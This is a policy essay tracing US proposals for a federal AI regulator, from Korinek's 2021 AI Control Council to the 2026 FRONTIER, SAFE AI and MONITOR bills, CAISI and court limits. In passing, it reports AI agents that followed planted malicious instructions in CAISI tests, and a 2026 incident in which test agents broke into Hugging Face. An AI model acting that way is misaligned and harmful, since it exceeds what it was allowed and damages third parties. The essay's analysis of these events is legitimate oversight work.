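Korinek did take a position six months later. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a Lawfare article with the same main title, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) called for a new federal body, which could sit inside the Commerce Department. If Commerce learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, they wrote, it was unclear what the government could do. The president had emergency powers and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against unfair business practices, but Congress had designed neither power for this purpose. For the riskiest systems, they suggested requiring a "safety case", in which the company would bear the burden of showing the regulator that its model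 is safe enough.

Much of the 2021 plan survived, including outside audits, monitoring and a body with its own technical experts. Requiring approval before release also fixed a flaw in that plan, under which the Council would have acted only after an assessment had found a risk. But placing the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American business, could create the kind of conflict that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission.

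The larger change was in what Korinek wanted to regulate. The 2023 definition leaves out recommendation systems and narrow scientific models such as AlphaFold. Of the three systems whose assessments he had sketched in 2021, only the language model resembles the new target. The harms he focused on also changed, from depression and political anger to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Anderljung and colleagues wanted other rules for present harms. The Facebook Files are weak evidence for their own proposal because the files documented harms that Facebook already knew about, while the case for frontier licensing in 2023 rested on a forecast. The white paper acknowledged that no model then in use appeared to be that dangerous.

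*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, which Korinek published in September 2024, listed eight challenges for economists, none of which was designing an American AI agency. He called for tougher antitrust policy and "novel forms of oversight", and his discussion of governance was mostly about international standards and institutions. In 2021 he had argued that no single company had enough reason to pay for research on controlling AI, and he now applied that argument to countries as well.

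### Existing agencies and Engler's alternative

Sectoral regulation leaves AI to the agencies that already oversee each field. On the day of the Senate hearing, Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, argued that a regulator needs to know the industry because harm in consumer finance is very different from harm in healthcare. She added that the United States had never created an agency for the internet. In a 2024 study of commercial aviation, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) similarly judged that existing legal powers were the most effective way to govern AI, at least in the near term.

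Korinek had already conceded part of this, since his Council would only have advised the highway safety regulator about self-driving cars. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, gave the best answer to the rest. In *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, published by Brookings, he argued that separate decisions by separate agencies do not add up to a national policy, and that the agencies would be working with old laws. The FTC's main statute, for example, dates from 1914. He wanted a new agency to identify a risk, work out a code of conduct with industry experts, and penalise companies that broke it.

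The internet is also an awkward example for Omaar because senators of both parties said at the hearing that Congress had failed on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

MacCarthy, a fellow at Brookings, set out another argument for a general AI agency, which he associated with Korinek. The argument was that checking a general-purpose model takes great skill in machine learning but not necessarily knowledge of banking or medicine, and one agency could lend that skill to other agencies. MacCarthy did not adopt the proposal. He favoured a digital regulator for social media, search and online shopping, and wrote that it should not oversee general-purpose AI.

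For AI in the rest of the economy, MacCarthy backed the main alternative to a new agency, a plan by his Brookings colleague Alex Engler. Engler wanted Congress to give existing agencies new powers over important algorithms in their own fields. The agencies could require companies to disclose their use of AI, let people correct their data or opt out, and ensure that their systems are accurate both overall and for protected groups. They could also inspect models and their training data. Suppose a bank's software rejects 5% of creditworthy white applicants and 12% of creditworthy Black applicants. The consumer finance regulator could obtain the model, find the difference and order the bank to correct it.

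Engler's plan would probably be faster to carry out than building an agency, and it suits decisions about loans, jobs and medical treatment. It does much less about a criminal who uses a language model to plan a cyberattack, because no sectoral regulator supervises him. MacCarthy proposed filling such gaps with laws against the harms themselves, such as a national privacy law, but these still would not let anyone stop the release of a dangerous model. Congress could adopt Engler's plan for everyday uses and also license a handful of frontier models, so the two approaches conflict less than the debate suggested.

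### Whether AI is one subject

Omaar also thought AI was too broad for any single regulator. She said one agency for all AI made as little sense as one for all human decisions. This is a strong objection to the 2021 Council, which was to deal with news feeds, protein models and chatbots. It is weaker against a regulator of frontier models, because a few companies build them with similar methods.

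A narrower regulator, however, needs a legal definition of what it regulates, and Anderljung and colleagues admitted that theirs was not precise enough for a law. They suggested starting with models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but programmers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Korinek cited an estimate that efficiency improves about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model without needing a licence, using 4 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 1.6 × 10²⁵ after two.

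Anderljung and colleagues proposed that the threshold might fall over time to allow for this, which would make it cover more and smaller developers. A definition based on danger has a similar drawback, CSET pointed out, because it would eventually include models far behind the state of the art. So a licensing law that at first covers only a few rich companies may later cover others.

### Capture and protection of incumbents

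Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. Marcus warned the senators that an agency might only appear to act, while its paperwork kept small competitors out. Altman shared the worry about small companies and said the pressure should fall on firms like his own. Suspicion remained that OpenAI had something to gain. A $20 million licence, for instance, would add 4% to the budget of a company that spends $500 million on a model, but 40% for a rival that spends $50 million.

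The white paper acknowledged both dangers. Anderljung and colleagues suggested exemptions for models that could not plausibly be dangerous, waiting periods before officials could take jobs in the industry, and a role for academics and civil society in writing the rules. Anderljung and Korinek added subsidies for smaller developers and stronger use of antitrust law. The exemptions would protect start-ups that build small models, but those trying to catch up with OpenAI would have to rely mostly on the subsidies and antitrust cases.

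Expertise is harder to secure, because a regulator of a few companies has few places besides those companies to find people who understand the technology. Blumenthal told the witnesses that if an agency lacked money and scientists, "you guys will run circles around 'em". The FDA had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024, while the FTC, which had done much of the existing work on AI, had $430 million in 2023, according to AI Now Institute's *The Food and Drug Administration*.

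The AI Now Institute cited an estimate that company fees pay for about 65% of the FDA's work, and companies negotiate with the agency over how it spends them. Congress could avoid this problem by funding an AI regulator from taxes, but it would then have to renew the funding every year.

### Drug approval as a model

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, examined Marcus's comparison with the FDA most closely. It brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers, journalists and computer scientists (AI Now Institute, *FDA for AI*, 2024) and published a full report, *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, in August 2024 (AI Now Institute, 2024). The findings rest on informed judgement rather than a test.

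The FDA is powerful because a company cannot sell a drug until the agency has reviewed the evidence. In *Lessons from the FDA Model*, the AI Now Institute found no such single checkpoint for AI. A retailer like Walmart may build a system for its own use and never sell it, and another firm may buy a model and alter it. The institute also explains that success is harder to define for AI. A drug trial can measure whether patients with one disease recover, but people use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks, and judging its performance takes knowledge of each field.

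A licence for frontier models avoids some of this. The regulator could require the licence at the start of a large training run, which is easier to identify than a sale, and test for a short list of dangers without having to establish that the model is useful. *Safe before sale* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023), a report by a British research body, likened large general-purpose models to the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. This is a better comparison than drugs because some of these devices contain software and the FDA has to keep monitoring them after approval.

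The Supreme Court's Loper Bright decision in June 2024 made any new regulator's job harder. For 40 years, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but they now decide for themselves what the law means. This is a particular problem for AI because the technology changes fast, so Congress has to write flexible laws about it. The AI Now Institute advised Congress to state expressly that the agency may interpret the law and settle major questions, but warned that courts might still object.

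The AI Now Institute found one clear strength in the FDA model, which was that the agency had created a field of knowledge about drugs by demanding evidence from companies. Haugen had complained in 2021 that only insiders understood Facebook. A regulator with the FDA's power to demand evidence could begin to help outsiders understand AI companies.

### The AI Safety Institute

The government adopted more limited measures than a new regulatory agency. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The threshold was just above the amount used to train the largest model then in use, so the requirement covered no existing model, as the AI Now Institute observed. Two days later the administration announced the AI Safety Institute,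 which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and does not regulate.

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their major new models before and after release. This gave the government some of the technical knowledge that Korinek had wanted from his proposed Council, but only with the companies' consent. The institute could not require companies to hand over a model, order changes or block a release.

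## Federal oversight and the agency bills, 2025 to December 2026

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, ending the requirement to report large training runs. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to concentrate on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to serve as the industry's main contact in government. Companies could still choose whether to submit their models.

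CAISI has done some of the technical work that Korinek wanted from his Council. In September 2025 it published tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Agents built on the most secure model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models tested to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

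Money limits how much of this a small office can do. In the spending agreement for 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million to establish the institute. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, that would cover 40 people for a year, with nothing left for computers. The FTC, which has few AI specialists, had 43 times that amount in 2023.

Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed an independent licensing body in 2023, but their bill of September 2025 turned to the Energy Department for expertise. The bill would have had the department test advanced systems and would have kept each one off the market until it met safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Within 360 days, the department would also have had to recommend a permanent form of oversight to Congress, with options including licensing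 and a new agency, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. The senators thus wanted about a year of testing before Congress decided whether it needed a new agency, whereas Korinek wanted Congress to create one first and let it learn as it worked.

### The June order and the dispute over state laws

During 2025 the White House was more interested in preemption, which means overriding state laws with a federal law on the same matter. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Bullock (2026) recounted in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration's attitude to AI risk changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026.

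At the start of June, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. The sponsors of a bill on the subject pointed out in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that participation was voluntary, but in practice the reviews seem to have become hard to refuse. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

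Those sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On June 4 they released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, ArcaMax reported. According to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Obernolte's office, the bill would have written CAISI into law, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary, but CAISI's guidelines and standards would have been voluntary.

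The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A state could still have regulated how a hospital used a model, but probably not how the developer trained it. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but that the preemption clause made it worse than nothing. Korinek had started with algorithmic discrimination and harm to young people's mental health, and the consumer group Public Citizen objected that the draft ignored both, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*.

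In July Obernolte and Trahan replaced the frontier part of the draft with a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would have stopped states only from passing new laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting by frontier developers. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have had 180 days to write the rules. The main justification for such a regulator is expertise, yet the bill gave the office a thin basis, a single line in its definitions, as the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* pointed out.

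### The summer's incidents and the September accord

In July 2026, according to the independent evaluator METR, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test joined in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other companies then disclosed break-ins by their own models. Members of Congress began to cite such incidents as a reason for binding rules, and the power to stop a dangerous model became a standard part of their bills.

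Senator Adam Schiff of California made the same comparison with Facebook that was central to Korinek's essay. "We failed on social media (and still are)," Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. By then Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps against harm (a duty of care) and let the government block unsafe models. The bill would also have overridden state laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

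The White House chose a voluntary approach. On September 29, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before those standards are set.

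### Three proposals before Congress

Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the text of their draft SAFE AI Act on December 2, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service. None of the three is law. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

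| | AI Control Council (2021) | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Advanced AI of any kind, chosen by size, computing power, reach or other criteria | Frontier models; in the July version, foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Advanced AI models | Frontier models |
| Who does the testing | Companies, through impact assessments, and the Council, through its own audits and experiments | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
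| Power to block release | Could restrict a system once an assessment had found a risk | Government could block dangerous models | No release without approval | Commerce secretary could block a model, with emergency powers almost from the start |
| Research role | Would fund research on controlling AI | Knowledge would come mainly from outside audits | Knowledge would come mainly from outside evaluations | Government would learn from its own tests |
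| Publication of findings | Council would publish the lessons of its assessments | In the July version, developers would issue transparency reports and large ones would publish safety frameworks | Outside evaluations would inform the decision on approval | Companies would have to report incidents and be more transparent |
| State law and existing agencies | Would advise, lead or work beside existing agencies, depending on the effect | New regulator in the Commerce Department; stronger state laws would stand | New regulator in the Commerce Department; stronger state laws would stand | New powers for the Commerce Department and CAISI; stronger state laws would stand |

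All three proposals include a version of Korinek's first power, to monitor AI development, but apply it to a much narrower set of systems. His Council could have decided which systems to monitor. The July FRONTIER Act set the threshold in the statute, at the same 10²⁶ operations that Romney's group had chosen in 2024, and added heavier duties for richer companies. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, a developer would have counted as "large" if it had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would then have had to publish a safety framework and submit an independent audit to the regulator each year.

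The SAFE AI Act comes closest to granting the second power Korinek proposes, to order assessments and run tests. Its evaluators would work inside the companies and examine a model before internal use as well as before release. The earlier check matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would leave testing to outside organisations, so the regulator would depend on their interpretation of the evidence.

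Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest beyond Korinek's third power, which is to restrict a system and enforce the remedy. Under the bill, a developer could not release an advanced model without approval, which puts the burden on the company instead of requiring the regulator to find a risk first. The SAFE AI Act would have a similar effect by requiring models to meet government safety standards and letting the commerce secretary block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

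The fourth power, to publish what the regulator learns, has fared worst. Under the July FRONTIER Act, companies would have written most of what the public could read. There is good reason to withhold some results about dangerous capabilities. But Facebook had also withheld its research on teenagers, and a company's report on its own product is a poor substitute for the independent account Korinek wanted.

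The SAFE AI Act also contains two provisions that Korinek did not ask for in 2021. The first would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a company asked a model to test the company's defences, and the model broke into a supplier's computers and did $3 million of damage, the developer would have to pay the supplier. This would make the externality a cost of doing business, much as Korinek and Balwit recommended in 2022. The second would let CAISI require companies to keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues concluded that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

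### What happened to the news feed

None of the three proposals targets recommendation systems, and the July FRONTIER Act leaves them far outside its scope. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill covers only foundation models, general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Facebook's F1, the recommendation model whose 12 trillion parameters had impressed Korinek, needed about 5 million operations for each example. It would have had to process 2 × 10¹⁹ examples to reach the threshold, or about 2.5 billion for every person on Earth.

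Newer recommendation models use far more computation, and one might eventually cross the computing threshold, but the regulator would still be looking for a different kind of harm. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the text of the July bill, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A feed that made teenagers depressed one at a time would not meet this definition, however many it affected, because the harm would not come from a single incident.

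A broader law is still possible. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks "and other AI harms", according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). But anyone who accepted Korinek's argument because of the Facebook Files would find little in the December proposals that deals with the problems those files described.

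### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

Both companies support federal regulation and would rely on outside auditors. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework includes evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports that outsiders could compare, third-party audits and conditions on what the government may buy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these requirements depend on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. An auditor can't certify that a model is safe enough if nobody has agreed how to measure safety.

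Anthropic wrote a draft bill, which *Politico* obtained in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The draft would also override some state laws.

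Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that this was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. If evaluators found that a model could help someone build a weapon within a year, the company could reply that the danger was not "imminent". Anthropic answered that the draft contained "sensible policies" that it had been advocating with federal and state lawmakers since June.

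The draft would let companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. This would rule out the crudest form of bribery, but evaluators would still want to be hired again the next year. Having a regulator assign evaluators to companies would address that problem better.

### Objections to the new bills

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that government vetting of AI models would be opaque and open to political influence. For example, an administration could delay a chatbot because it disliked the chatbot's answers about the president, cite national security, and keep the evidence secret. Companies that needed approval for their next model would have a reason to comply quietly.

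This is a serious problem for any licensing law, and the sponsors have only part of an answer. Jacobs and her colleagues promise "strong government oversight and due process" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A statute with written criteria and a right of appeal would at least improve on the voluntary reviews, in which a company under government pressure has no legal standard to cite. So Cato's objection applies at least as much to the present arrangement as to the bills.

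Safety groups have the opposite concern. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The revised FRONTIER Act would let states exceed the federal minimum, but it has no binding federal safety standards, so a company could write an undemanding safety plan, follow it and pass its audit.

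The best defence of Trahan's approach is that the science of testing is immature. If Congress orders an agency to set standards before anyone can measure the risk, the agency may write bad ones that are hard to change. Publishing the companies' plans would let outsiders compare them in the meantime. This is a reason to begin with company plans, but the bill would be stronger if it required the regulator to replace them with its own standards as the tests improved.

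The SAFE AI Act has the binding standards, but most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Hashim and colleagues considered this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. The commerce secretary would have emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, which would cover the worst cases if the government recognised them in time, but it would have to do so before the evaluators had started work in the companies. The July FRONTIER Act allowed only 180 days for its rules, so a shorter deadline is conceivable, although the regulator had less to do under those rules.

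### Limits set by the Supreme Court

The Loper Bright ruling ended judges' deference to agencies on unclear laws, which would matter for phrases such as "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" in the FRONTIER Act's July text. If a regulator blocked a model for falling short of an acceptable level, the company could ask a judge to read the phrase differently. Congress could reduce this risk by expressly letting the regulator define such terms, as the AI Now Institute advised. Judges still give weight to an agency's findings of fact, so a finding that a model can help design a pathogen would be safer in court than an opinion about what "acceptable" means.

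The other limit concerns the president's control over the regulator. In 1935, in Humphrey's Executor, the Supreme Court upheld a law that let presidents dismiss members of the FTC only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, in March 2025 without claiming any of these. That September, in Trump v. Slaughter, the Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered whether such protections are constitutional, with three justices dissenting. Members of an AI Control Council built on the FTC's model could therefore be dismissed after a quarrel with the president.

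The December proposals would not depend on that protection, since all three put the regulator in the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the president can dismiss at will. This makes the choice of testers more important. Government evaluators are less likely than outside ones to soften a report to please a company, but they are easier for a president to control because their superiors answer to the White House. A law could use both and require each to publish its disagreements with the other, except for details that would help an attacker.

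### Korinek in 2026

In July 2026 Korinek co-organised a statement called "We Must Act Now". It calls for institutions to deal with advanced AI but does not name an agency, so it neither renews nor withdraws the proposal for the Council. He also heads Anthropic's research on transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the economy as deeply as the industrial revolution did. The Council and all three of the December proposals would have regulated Anthropic.

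His position gives him an interest in how Congress regulates frontier models, which is relevant to what he writes on the subject now but not to his 2021 essay. He wrote that essay as a university economist, and in it he called for a regulator with wider reach than the one in Anthropic's draft bill.
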